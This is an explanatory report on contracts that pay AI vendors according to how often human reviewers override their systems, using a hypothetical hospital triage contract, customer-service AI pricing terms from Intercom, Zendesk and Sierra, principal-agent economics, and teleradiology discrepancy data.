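# Paying AI vendors by how often humans override their systems

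## Human review of AI outputs and payment by results

Organisations that buy an artificial intelligence (AI) system often have a person review its outputs before making a decision. Some also tie the pay of the vendor, the company that supplies the system, to this reviewer's verdicts. The vendor earns more when the reviewer accepts an output and less when the reviewer rejects or changes it. This is a kind of performance-based contract, in which part of the payment depends on measured results, in this case how often the reviewer disagrees with the system. The reviewer normally works for the buyer and may never deal with the vendor.

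There is a good argument for basing an AI vendor's pay on how often people override its system. Whether such contracts work depends on why people disagree with the system and on what the vendor can do to reduce disagreement besides improving it.

### The triage example

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that drafts triage decisions, which sort emergency patients by urgency. A nurse enters a new patient's complaint and vital signs, the system proposes a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), and the nurse accepts or changes it. Each month, the hospital sees 10,000 patients and pays the vendor $100,000, minus $20 for each draft that a nurse changes. If nurses change one draft in ten, the vendor receives $80,000.

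Hospitals already use systems like the one in this imaginary contract. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one at three American emergency departments. It estimates each patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or a hospital bed, converts those risks into a recommended triage level within seconds, and adds a plain-language explanation. Nurses can assign a different level. Nine Shanghai emergency departments that took part in the survey *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* use another such system.

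*An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites Canadian and Australian studies in which AI recommendations matched the assessments of expert nurses 76% to 92% of the time. If the nurses at the imaginary hospital disagreed with the AI as often as those experts did, and changed every draft they disagreed with, the vendor's monthly fee would be between $52,000 and $84,000. This is a rough guide at best, because nurses may judge differently when they start with a draft than when they start with a blank form.

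Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* lists this kind of deal as fixed-fee pricing with performance adjustments, in which the customer pays a base fee and gets some of it back if performance falls below an agreed threshold. The hospital's version has no threshold, and every change costs the vendor the same amount. Under per-resolution pricing, by contrast, the customer pays only for each request that the system resolves.

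### Override, referral, reversal and silence

A contract has to be more precise than everyday talk of humans "disagreeing with the AI", because at least four different events can be described that way or go unnoticed when no disagreement is reported.

An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change an output before it takes effect. For example, a triage system proposes level 4 for a man with indigestion, but the nurse changes it to level 2 because his colour worries her. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of outputs that reviewers saw, and the acceptance rate is one minus the override rate.

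In a referral, the system passes the case to a nurse instead of drafting an answer, so the nurse has nothing to override. Under the hospital's contract, a referral costs the vendor nothing, although the nurse does all the work. Contract lawyers already count referrals and overrides separately. *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's guide to buying AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, lists a "human-handoff rate" and a "rework rate" as distinct measures of performance.

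A reversal comes later than an override, when a decision has already taken effect and an appeal body changes it or the same request succeeds on resubmission. It usually depends on somebody with enough at stake, and enough stamina, to contest the decision, whereas an override depends on a reviewer who looks at the case as a matter of routine. Triage decisions are seldom reversed, since nobody appeals against a place in a queue that has already moved. Reversals are more relevant to insurance, as in the WISeR programme of the American public insurer Medicare, where private companies screen requests for treatment.

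If a nurse moves on to the next patient without touching the draft, the software records it as accepted. She may have checked the draft and agreed with it, or she may have been distracted by someone shouting. The record is identical in both cases, so the acceptance rate counts both as agreement.

Even when software requires an answer, it can make one answer easier to give than the other. *Mobile Decision Support Tool for Emergency Departments and Mass Casualty Incidents (EDIT)* describes a triage tool in which the nurse agrees or disagrees with each recommendation and gives a rationale only when she disagrees. This is a sensible way to learn from objections, but it also makes agreeing quicker. When a nurse accepts a wrong draft, the hospital pays the same under its contract as it would for a correct one.

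### Why buyers want a person to check

The simplest reason is that the nurse can see the patient. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* points out that triage systems are trained on past records and lack the patient's full medical and emotional context. Some of their weaknesses are well known. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, read too high in patients with darker skin, so a system that doesn't adjust for this can miss dangerously low oxygen. Systems trained mostly on typical male heart attacks can miss the fatigue, nausea or jaw pain that women often report. A nurse who knows about these weaknesses can correct for them if she has the time and authority.

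A second reason is that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Emergency triage systems can be classed as high-risk. The Commission's *Essential Services* guidance lists, as an example, AI that ranks emergency-department patients without assessing or diagnosing them. These duties do not yet apply, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, recent amendments moved the start date for this group of systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

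Buyers also have to check AI outputs because vendors often won't take responsibility for them. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), another law firm's guide, reports that in most generative AI agreements the vendor disclaims all liability for accuracy. Standard software contracts typically guarantee that the service will be available but include little about whether its answers will be right.

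### Why buyers turn to payment by results

A hospital cannot measure the quality of a triage system very well before signing a contract. If it could, it would have little need to tie the fee to results, because it could pay what the system was worth. Mayer Brown notes that the outputs of these systems vary from run to run, so one successful test proves little, and recommends statistical testing against an agreed set of cases. But good performance on those cases does not guarantee good performance on the hospital's future patients.

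Even experience with a system may not settle what it is worth. Levin and colleagues, some of whom work for the medical-equipment companies Danaher and Radiometer, calculated the highest price per visit at which a triage tool would pay for itself if it made a crowded department 5% more efficient. They got $66.02 when they treated most of the department's costs as fixed, but $4.69 when they treated cost per visit as constant. At the imaginary hospital's full fee of $10 a patient, the tool would save money by the first method and lose money by the second. Both figures concern throughput and money, not how often the system put a patient at the wrong level.

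Payment by results helps buyers who can't judge a product in advance by making the price depend on how it performs. Faegre Drinker advises buyers to write accuracy rates, error rates and similar measures into their contracts. But measuring accuracy requires someone to establish the right answer in each case, so counting overrides looks like an easier substitute.

### The case for charging vendors for overrides

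Overrides are easy to count because the software already stores both the draft triage level and the final one, and a line of code can compare them. The counts are also available immediately. The obvious alternative, patient outcomes, is slow to measure and hard to interpret. Few patients collapse in the waiting room, and a woman whom the nurse moved up the queue may do well because the nurse moved her up.

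The charge also makes the vendor bear some of the cost of bad drafts. Under a flat fee, the hospital pays for each bad draft and then pays for a nurse's time to correct it. Mayer Brown proposes that whoever has the practical ability to make a decision should carry more of the risk from it. The vendor, not the nurses, can train and update the model, so it seems odd for the hospital to bear the whole cost of the model's mistakes.

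Another argument for the override charge is that it gives buyers some evidence of a product's quality before it is used with patients. A vendor with a poor product would lose more under the charge than one that expects few overrides, so it is less likely to accept. The evidence would be stronger if vendors could reduce overrides only by producing better drafts.

### What economic theory adds

Economists call the hospital's difficulty a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, but cannot observe the agent's effort, so it can pay only for a result that the effort partly determines. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) writes the result as x = e + ε, where e is the agent's effort and ε is everything the agent does not control. The principal pays αx + β, a fixed sum β plus α for each unit of measured result. In the example,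 the hospital is the principal, the vendor is the agent, each override lowers x by one, and α is $20. ε includes a bad week of influenza or a run of shifts with an unusually strict nurse.

If a unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal and the agent dislikes risk, the best α is 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of ε, and c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. A noisier measure lowers the best α, but never to zero. The lecture also gives the informativeness principle, under which an extra signal is worth including in the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's actions that the existing signals lack. Overrides surely meet this condition, which is probably the best theoretical argument for paying on them.

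It holds, however, in a model where the agent has only one task, and vendors have several. The vendor's engineers can reduce the errors that nurses notice or look for the ones nurses miss, and time spent on one is not available for the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that when tasks compete for the agent's attention, paying for a task that is easy to measure draws effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. Their opening example is the dispute over paying teachers by test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favor of drill. The harder the neglected task is to measure, the less pay should depend on the measured one. If the neglected task is essential and cannot be measured at all, the best contract is a flat fee.

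That extreme result holds only if the agent is willing to do some decent work without a bonus. A vendor that hopes for a renewal or has a reputation to protect probably meets this condition. Other vendors may not, and a flat fee would get very little decent work from them.

Holmström's lecture also treats a worse case, in which the second activity is worthless to the principal but still raises the measure. Let e₁ be work that makes drafts more accurate, and e₂ work that only makes nurses less likely to change them. The hospital values only e₁, but the measured result is x = e₁ + e₂. Suppose each kind of work costs the vendor half its square. If the hospital pays α per unit of x, the vendor supplies α of each, and the total gain to both parties is α − α². That gain peaks at one quarter, when α is one half. At α = 1, which would be the ideal rate if e₂ did not exist, the gain is zero because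 the cost of the wasted work cancels the net gain from the useful work. This result does not require noise or a vendor who dislikes risk, only that e₂ be possible.

Gaming means improving the measured number without improving what it was meant to measure. Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that pushed its branch managers to sell more products to each customer. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and the penalties came to $185 million.

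The general version is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. In its popular form, it says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. It is not a strict law, since some targets hold up tolerably well, but it is useful as a warning about evidence. A hospital may find that its override rate tracked real errors closely for years when no payment depended on it, but this does not establish that the rate will keep tracking them once the vendor's fee depends on it.

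### Automation bias

Whether e₂ is possible depends largely on the reviewers. If nurses caught every bad draft and left every good one alone, the vendor could reduce overrides only by writing better drafts. People don't review machines that reliably, and they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when their own judgment or the evidence should have prevailed. Article 14 also uses the term, for a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Mistaken agreement is automation bias when a nurse would have chosen the right level on her own but drops it because the screen shows another. If she weighs the draft carefully and still gets it wrong, she has made an ordinary error.

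Triage is a likely place for over-reliance on AI. Nurses have three to five minutes to take in a patient's complaint, vital signs and history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, warns that clinicians can over-rely on software recommendations, especially when time is short, according to *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a summary of the agency's recent guidance by the law firm AGG.

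Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a vendor that provides a high-risk system to supply it in a way that helps reviewers stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. Under the hospital's contract, however, the vendor loses $20 each time a reminder of this tendency leads a nurse to change a draft.

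## How contracts count and price disagreement

Even with a clause as simple as the imaginary hospital's $20 charge for each changed draft, two honest people could disagree about the bill. A nurse might change a level and then change it back, or a doctor might change it an hour later. The hospital and the vendor need to agree in advance which of these changes cost $20.

Customer service is the best place to see how vendors settle such details, because several vendors publish their terms. Their AI systems answer the customers of a shop, bank or airline, and the business pays the vendor for conversations that end well. The disagreement usually comes from a customer who asks to speak to a person, not from a professional who reviews the AI's work, so the example applies only partly to hospitals. The problems of drafting the contract are still much the same.

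### The parts of a payment clause

A clause must first specify which event changes the vendor's pay and the window in which that event counts. If the hospital's window closes when the nurse saves the form, the doctor's later change costs the vendor nothing. If it stays open until the patient goes home, the vendor also loses $20 when a patient gets worse in the waiting room and moves up the queue, even if the original level was right.

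If the contract depends on a rate instead of a count, the parties also need to agree on which drafts to include in the denominator. Suppose nurses change 100 drafts out of 1,000 but never open 200 of the others. The override rate is 10% if every draft counts and 12.5% if only the drafts they opened count. The hospital's actual clause avoids this problem by charging for each change.

A vendor's incentives depend as much on how pay responds to the measure as on the measure itself. Instead of charging for each override, a contract could set a threshold. The hospital might pay $100,000 if nurses change no more than 1,000 of the month's 10,000 drafts, and $80,000 otherwise. The 1,001st change would then cost the vendor $20,000, and no other change would cost it anything. The vendor would have a strong reason to prevent one more change if it were close to the threshold at the end of the month,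 but no such reason if it were already far past it.

The hospital could instead offer a bonus, guaranteeing $80,000 a month and adding $20 for each change by which the total fell below 1,000. If nurses changed 500 drafts, the vendor would earn $90,000, as under the original clause. If they changed 2,000, it would earn $80,000 instead of $60,000, so the hospital would bear the cost of changes beyond 1,000.

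Finally, the parties have to decide who keeps the record and how to count cases where nobody reacts. The hospital treats an untouched draft as accepted. Customer-service vendors face the same choice when a customer stops replying.

### What Fin, Zendesk and Sierra charge for

Intercom sells customer-service software, including Fin, an AI system that answers customers' questions. Fin costs $0.99 per "outcome", with at most one charge per conversation, according to its pricing page. Intercom's competitor Zendesk charges $1.50 for each resolution a buyer commits to in advance and $2 for each one bought as needed, according to Tutova (2026), in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*. Sierra, which sells only AI systems and no staff licences, negotiates its rate with each buyer and does not publish it, according to *Sierra AI Pricing*, published by its rival Fin.

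The three companies treat the awkward cases differently.

| What happens | Fin | Zendesk, standard plans | Sierra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer leaves without replying | $0.99 after 24 hours, if Fin's last message was an answer | A charge after 72 hours, if a language model judges the request resolved | Depends on the criteria agreed with the buyer |
| The customer comes back | No charge, if the customer returns to the same conversation | No charge if the customer asks for more help within 72 hours; no stated refund after that | Depends on the criteria agreed with the buyer |
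| The AI hands over at a point the buyer planned | $0.99 | No charge | Usually no charge, though routing may carry a fee per conversation |
| The customer demands a person | No charge, with one exception | No charge | Usually no charge |

Sierra's column is vague because its public terms are vague. In *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, Sierra promises to set clear criteria for each outcome before the work starts and, "in most cases", not to charge for unresolved or escalated conversations. It gives no general rule for silence or returning customers. For simple greeting and routing, it suggests charging by the number of conversations, whatever their result.

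### When silence counts as success

Intercom charges the same for two kinds of resolution. In a confirmed resolution, the customer writes something like "that helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours. Intercom says that a customer who leaves because the answer frustrated them counts as an assumed resolution. In *Pricing por resultado en IA*, a Spanish commentary on these contracts, Velasco (2026) objects that the buyer pays the same whether the customer closes the window satisfied or fed up.

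Intercom doesn't charge the buyer when a customer goes silent after a clarifying question from Fin, because Fin hasn't answered yet. Fin also passes customers to a person at no charge when it detects frustration, but this protects the buyer only when the frustration shows in what the customer types.

In *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's longer billing guide, Sher writes that Intercom promises not to charge if a customer explicitly asks for a person at any point, but the guide also includes an exception. Buyers can have Fin collect information from a customer before a handoff. If a customer asks for a person, Fin asks for these details, and the customer then gives up, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. The exception may come up rarely, but it means a buyer can pay for a conversation in which the customer clearly rejected the AI.

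Other vendors have copied the basic rule. SparrowDesk, a smaller company, also waits 24 hours, then bills for an assumed resolution if the customer hasn't replied. Fin doesn't wait on phone calls. Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes* (2026) defines a voice outcome as a call that ends after the caller has asked a question and received at least one answer.

Zendesk waits longer, until a conversation has gone 72 hours without a follow-up, and then uses a large language model to check whether the AI dealt with the request. If the conversation passes, Zendesk calls it a "verified resolution" and charges for it. If it fails, Zendesk calls it a "contained resolution" and does not charge.

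This is better than treating every silence as a success, since the model can catch an answer that was irrelevant or incomplete. But the model has only the text, so if the AI tells a customer that a refund will arrive on Friday, the conversation may look finished even if the refund never comes. Zendesk's measurement guide, *Automated resolution rate*, recommends excluding abandoned chats, cases where the user gives up and repeat contacts about the same problem. A model that reads only one conversation can't reliably find all of these.

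There is a reasonable case for charging when a customer doesn't reply. Someone who wanted to know a shop's opening hours has no reason to write back after getting them. If vendors earned money only from confirmed successes, they would go unpaid for helping many satisfied people, and they might pester customers to confirm. Confirmation is also weak evidence of success, because polite people write "ok thanks" to answers that didn't help.

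### Customers who come back

A longer window catches more failures, but it delays the bill. Intercom avoids the delay by charging early and refunding later. If a customer returns to a conversation that Fin had counted as resolved and asks for more help, Intercom removes the charge, even in a later billing period. The refund applies only if the customer returns to the same conversation, not if they phone the shop or open a new chat.

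Zendesk's definitions don't address a customer who returns after the 72 hours have passed. In *tag ai agent automated resolution on tickets initially reported as resolved*, a Zendesk user forum thread from before the May 2026 changes, buyers complained that a case kept its "automated resolution" label after a customer reopened it and staff took over. These user reports concern a label, so they don't establish what Zendesk finally billed.

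Windows can also be much shorter than the headline figure. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, which describes the rules before May 2026, gives 72 hours for email. For its advanced chat product, the default was two hours after the first message, although buyers could extend it to 72. Under those rules, Zendesk also treated one person's visits through different channels or devices as separate interactions, so someone who got a bad answer by chat and then wrote an email could be recorded as two people.

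### Why Intercom began charging for some handoffs

Until March 2026, Intercom charged only when Fin resolved a conversation without a person's help. On 12 March it replaced "resolutions" with "outcomes", a wider category that includes resolutions and what it calls procedure handoffs. A procedure is a series of steps that the buyer designs, such as identifying a customer, looking up a disputed payment and passing the case to the billing team. If Fin completes the steps and hands the case over where the buyer told it to, Intercom now charges $0.99. In this report's terms, the handoff is a referral that the buyer planned. Intercom also charges for sorting sales leads, at $9.99 for each one that meets the buyer's criteria and $0.99 for each one that doesn't.

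Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Fin had started to handle multi-step problems such as subscription changes and transaction disputes, and some buyers' policies required a person to confirm the result. Fin could gather the facts and do much of the work, but Intercom earned nothing because a person finished the case. The company argues that full automation isn't always appropriate, and that buyers should be able to include a person without the case being priced as if Fin had failed.

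That argument is good but incomplete. It is strange to penalise a vendor for a human check that the buyer requested, but Intercom's own costs probably mattered too, although the post doesn't mention them. Fin does work in every conversation, including those that earn Intercom nothing. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom originally set the price at $0.99 when it expected each resolution to cost it $1.21, though it later reached healthy margins.

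The new rule is less convincing on price, because the buyer pays $0.99 whether Fin finishes the job or leaves part of it to an employee, whose time the buyer also pays for. Zendesk, by contrast, charges nothing on its standard plans for an "assisted escalation," in which its AI collects data and checks the customer's identity before a person resolves the case.

The charge also depends on where the buyer writes the handoff instruction. An instruction to hand over billing disputes costs the buyer $0.99 per handoff if it is part of a procedure, but nothing if it is an escalation rule for the whole account. Intercom says that the procedure handoff is a designed result, while the escalation rule is a safety net. Handoffs are also free when Fin cannot answer, which gives Intercom a financial reason to prefer that Fin answer rather than hand off.

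Zendesk Unlimited, a plan now in early access, does not distinguish between issues resolved by AI and by humans. Buyers pay from $0.99 for an eligible issue resolved "by AI, a human, or both", Tutova reports. The vendor still earns its fee when a person takes over, as long as the issue is resolved, but the price no longer shows how often the AI needed help.

### The same thousand conversations under three definitions

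Suppose an online shop's AI has 1,000 customer conversations in a month. In 400 of them, the customer confirms that the AI solved the problem. In another 250, the customer gets an answer and stops replying. The AI hands 200 to a person, as the shop planned, and in the remaining 150 the customer demands a person. The vendor charges $0.99 per success, with no monthly base fee.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Bill | Bill per confirmed solution |
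|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed solutions only | 400 | $396.00 | $0.99 |
| Confirmed solutions and silence | 650 | $643.50 | $1.61 |
| Confirmed solutions, silence and planned handoffs | 850 | $841.50 | $2.10 |

The second row is close to Intercom's rule before March 2026, and the third is close to its current rule. The bill more than doubles from the first row to the third, although the AI did the same work. The March change alone would add $198, or 31%, but it would not affect the bill of a shop that used no procedures.

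The last column makes the vendor look worse than it should, because some of the silent customers were surely satisfied. Let s be the share of them whose problem the AI really solved. The shop doesn't know s, but under the second definition its bill is $643.50 regardless, so it pays 643.50/(400 + 250s) dollars per real solution. That is $0.99 if s is 1, about $1.23 if s is 0.5, and about $1.61 if s is 0.

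The vendor, however, gains $0.99 each time a customer who would have asked for a human agent quietly gives up. Better answers can reduce these requests, but so can making the button for a human agent hard to find. In the model from Holmström's lecture, improving the answers is e₁, the useful work, and hiding the button is e₂, which only improves the measure. Intercom's free handoff for frustrated customers is some evidence that it doesn't exploit this incentive as fully as it could. Intercom also needs to keep its buyers, who can read the transcripts.

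### Rates, thresholds and denominators

A customer's bill can change without a change in the published success rate. After the March change, Intercom kept its old definition of Fin's resolution rate, the share of conversations that Fin resolves without a person. The shop in the example would report a rate of 65% while paying for 85% of its conversations.

Zendesk's change in May had the opposite effect. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the company used to divide verified resolutions by all conversations, including small talk and escalations. It now adds contained resolutions to the numerator, so the rate rises without any change in the AI or the bill. If the language model approved all 400 confirmed solutions and 150 of the 250 silent conversations, the shop's rate would rise from 55% to 65%, but Zendesk would still bill for the same 550 conversations.

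These definitions matter more when a large payment depends on a threshold. Intercom promises high-volume buyers in Fin's Guarantee Success Program $1 million if they don't reach a resolution rate of 65%. It put Fin's average rate at 67% in March 2026, only two points above the threshold. A large buyer with the same proportions as the shop would have a rate of exactly 65%. If the programme uses Intercom's usual definition, one silent customer who came back could push that rate below the threshold and cost Intercom $1 million, compared with $0.99 under the ordinary clause. If only confirmed solutions counted, the buyer's rate would be 40%.

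Fini (2024), another vendor, offers large companies a 90-day trial for which they owe nothing if automated resolutions fall below 90% of "eligible queries". It also sets a customer-satisfaction test. The resolution rate depends heavily on which queries count as eligible. Excluding the shop's planned handoffs would raise its rate from 65% to 81%, and also excluding customers who demanded a person would raise it to 100%.

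Intercom also offers new buyers a refund that doesn't depend on any rate. Under Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025), a buyer who has used Fin in at least 250 paid conversations can request a refund of up to $1 million within 90 days, without giving a reason. Intercom can't avoid paying by redefining a resolution. But the offer is available only once, so it doesn't deter overcounting in the second year.

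### Who keeps the count

In these contracts the vendor usually records the events that decide its own pay. Velasco calls a vendor in this position a referee on the payroll. Intercom's systems, for example, send each billable event to the payment company Stripe, which adds them up and produces the invoice. Stripe can check the addition but cannot independently verify whether a customer got help.

Zendesk says a dedicated AI evaluation model independently confirms its charges. The evaluator is separate from the AI that answered the customer, but Zendesk runs both. Zendesk would earn less if it made the evaluator stricter, so the buyer has a reason to check it, though this doesn't mean the evaluator is biased.

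Buyers can do some of this checking. Intercom lets them open the conversations behind their charges. Since May 2026 Zendesk has provided a table with the case number, type of automation and time of each charged resolution, and it keeps the data for up to two years. These records make it easy to find a charge for a conversation that obviously went wrong. But a buyer would have to contact a sample of the silent customers and ask them.

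### How common clauses tied to professionals are

Clauses that depend on the customer's reaction are well established in customer-service AI. Rike and Buchanan cite a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. That figure covers outcomes of every kind. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI has begun offering outcome-based pricing to some major customers, and that Salesforce and others are moving toward it.

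Clauses that depend on a professional's overrides are much harder to find, and there seems to be no published count of them. The publications by Mayer Brown and Deloitte show that lawyers and accountants have considered the elements of such a clause, but not that many buyers and vendors have signed one. Medicare is a rare case with public terms, but it ties some contractors' pay to reversals, which are not the same as overrides. Override clauses are probably uncommon, though the evidence is weak because a hospital and its vendor could agree on one privately.

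Even in customer service, an employee's disagreement may not affect the price. Intercom told buyers at a public event that they wouldn't pay for a resolution if an employee replied after Fin. It later corrected this in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on its user forum, saying that only a customer's request for more help cancels the charge. So if an employee notices that Fin gave a wrong answer and writes to the customer to correct it, the buyer still pays if the customer never asked for more help.

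Zendesk has come closer to tying its charges to professional disagreement. Under its older rules for some automatic email replies, Zendesk counted a resolution only if neither the customer nor an employee replied publicly within 72 hours, so an employee's public correction in that time cancelled the charge. This wasn't quite an override, because the customer had already received the AI's reply. Zendesk stopped charging for one group of these replies in May 2026.

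Evidence from customer service therefore needs care when applied to triage nurses. A customer knows whether the problem is still there but may be too tired or annoyed to say so. A nurse can't move on without recording a triage level, but she may never learn that the level she accepted was wrong.

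## What an override rate measures

At the imaginary hospital, the vendor loses $20 whenever a nurse changes a draft, whether the draft was right or wrong. The number of changes in a month therefore depends on the nurses as well as on the system.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Let e be the system's error rate, the share of its drafts that are wrong. Let d be the share of wrong drafts that nurses catch and change, and f the share of correct drafts that they change by mistake. Wrong drafts that nurses change make up e·d of the total. Correct drafts make up 1 − e of the total, and nurses change f of them, which adds (1 − e)·f. The override rate o is the sum:

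o = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The missed errors, the wrong drafts that nurses accept, make up e·(1 − d) of the total. They are not part of o.

Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong, and nurses catch 80% of these and change 2% of the correct ones. The override rate is 8% + 1.8% = 9.8%, and missed errors are 2% of all drafts. Now suppose either that the vendor halves the system's error rate, or that the system stays the same and the nurses catch half as many errors, perhaps because they are busier or have come to trust it.

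| | Error rate | Share of errors caught | Override rate | Missed errors per 10,000 drafts | Vendor's monthly fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 80% | 9.8% | 200 | $80,400 |
| Errors halve | 5% | 80% | 5.9% | 100 | $88,200 |
| Vigilance halves | 10% | 40% | 5.8% | 600 | $88,400 |

The vendor earns $200 more when the nurses become half as vigilant than when it makes the system twice as accurate. The hospital wanted the more accurate system, and the drop in vigilance leaves it with three times as many missed errors.

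Checking the changed drafts wouldn't help the hospital tell these two cases apart. In both, the nurses changed 400 wrong drafts, along with 190 correct ones in the first case and 180 in the second. An expert who reviewed every override would find about 68% justified in the first case and 69% in the second. The cases differ in the drafts that nobody changed, of which 100 were wrong in one case and 600 in the other. Finding those errors takes a separate check of accepted drafts, such as a blind review, which a contract can require.

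If the hospital knew d and f, it could calculate the system's error rate from the override rate, using e = (o − f)/(d − f). Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. But the answer is very sensitive to d. With an override rate of 5.8% and f at 2%, the system's error rate is 4.9% if nurses catch 80% of errors, 10% if they catch 40%, and 21% if they catch 20%.

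The formula can also be unfair to the vendor. Because most drafts are correct, a small rise in f has a large effect on the override rate. If the nurses become more cautious and start changing 4% of correct drafts instead of 2%, the override rate goes from 9.8% to 11.6%, and the vendor loses another $3,600 a month even though the drafts are as good as before.

The value of d may also change when the system improves. Suppose half of the system's errors are obvious and nurses catch all of them, while the other half are subtle and nurses catch 60%. The average is still 80%. If the vendor fixes only the obvious errors, the override rate falls to 4.9% and the fee rises to $90,200, which is more than the vendor would earn by halving both kinds. The nurses have fewer drafts to correct, which is worth something, but they still miss 200 errors a month.

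All of this treats a draft as either right or wrong, but in real triage experts disagree about some patients, and a nurse can replace one wrong level with another. The main problem exists even without that simplification. Radiologists have counted their disagreements for decades, so we can use their records to see whether the problem matters in practice.

### How a teleradiology company arrives at 99.8%

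In teleradiology, radiologists read scans from a distance, often at night. According to CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, the remote radiologist sends a preliminary report, and the next day a radiologist at the patient's own hospital rereads the scan and writes the final one. The local radiologist is roughly like the nurse in the triage example, although emergency doctors may already have acted on the first report.

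*Longitudinal Study of Quality Metrics* (Michel and Shields, 2010) reports how often client hospitals disagreed with radiologists at Virtual Radiologic (vRad), a large American teleradiology company. From 2007 to 2009, vRad's radiologists wrote 4,879,715 preliminary reports, and the hospitals reported discrepancies in 17,429 of them, or 0.36%. A vRad committee reviewed these discrepancies. It classified 4,944 as "no QA", which means the committee believed vRad's radiologist was right, and set aside another 2,269 as incidental findings or small typing errors. That left 10,216 discrepancies, or 0.209% of reports, and the company reported an accuracy of 99.8%. Michel was an officer and shareholder of vRad, and Shields was an employee.

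The committee removed 41% of the clients' complaints. This may be justified, because local radiologists make mistakes too, and the committee was trying to subtract the overrides that come from f. But the published figure includes no matching search for missed errors among the 4.86 million reports that drew no complaint, so the adjustment could only raise the published accuracy.

A complaint also takes some effort, because the local radiologist has to notice the error, decide it is worth reporting and submit a request through vRad's online portal. *Interpretations of Examinations Outside of Radiologists' Fellowship Training*, a study of 5,883,980 vRad scans from 2012 to 2016, describes these submissions as voluntary. For vRad, d is therefore the share of errors that local radiologists notice multiplied by the share of noticed errors that they report. If they noticed 80% of errors and reported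 a quarter of those, d would be 20%.

In that later study, the committee counted 8,444 major discrepancies, or 0.14% of scans, and 17,208 minor ones. On advanced scans, radiologists who had specialised in the relevant part of the body had a major discrepancy rate of 0.26%, compared with 0.18% for those who had specialised in something else. This is hard to explain if discrepancies measure errors. It seems more likely that the specialists got harder scans, or that local radiologists treated their reports differently, than that specialists are worse at their own specialty, but the discrepancy counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

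vRad now advertises an accuracy of 99.87%, or 1.3 major misses per 1,000 readings. This looks like a small improvement on 99.8%, but the older figure also counted minor discrepancies. If Michel and Shields had counted only the ones that the committee classed as significant, they would have reported 99.94%.

The company also has a check that doesn't rely on clients. Its AI compares signed reports with the images and looks for eight dangerous conditions, such as a tear in the aorta. vRad says this finds more than 2,000 errors a year among 6.7 million scans. At 1.3 major misses per 1,000 scans, vRad would have about 8,700 a year, so the two figures are compatible. But vRad doesn't say how many of these errors clients would have reported.

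### What researchers find when they read scans again

Researchers find far more disagreement. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites the radiologist Leonard Berlin's average error rates of 3–5% in daily practice and 30% in retrospective studies. The second figure is about 150 times vRad's 0.2%.

We can't conclude that vRad's clients overlook 149 errors out of 150, because retrospective studies often start with people who turned out to be ill. In one of the studies that the same article lists, Forrest and colleagues reviewed the earlier chest X-rays of patients who had since been diagnosed with lung cancer, and found that radiologists had failed to report visible lesions in 40% of cases. All of those patients had cancer, unlike most people who get a chest X-ray.

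*A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) gives this as one reason why routine reviews find so little. Most disagreements concern something the first radiologist missed, and a normal scan usually has nothing to miss. If radiologists miss one abnormality in ten, they will make errors on 1% of scans when 10% of the scans are abnormal, and on 8% when 80% are. The gap between routine practice and research would then come from e, and we'd learn nothing about d.

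Studies also count many disagreements that don't matter much to the patient. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* found three studies of trauma patients' CT scans in which the first and second readings differed in 26% to 37% of cases. In one of them, the second reading changed the patient's care in only 2.3% of cases. For abdominal CT, a second reader who could see the first report disagreed with 17% of readings, and treatment changed in 3%.

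A fairer comparison counts only major discrepancies and separates studies by whether the second radiologist had seen the first report. A meta-analysis of 58 studies, covering about 388,000 CT scans, did this. Its overall rate of major discrepancies was 2.4%, a figure that *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams* also reports. The rate was 2.0% in the 43 studies where the second radiologist was not blind to the first report, and 12.1% in the five where the second radiologist was.

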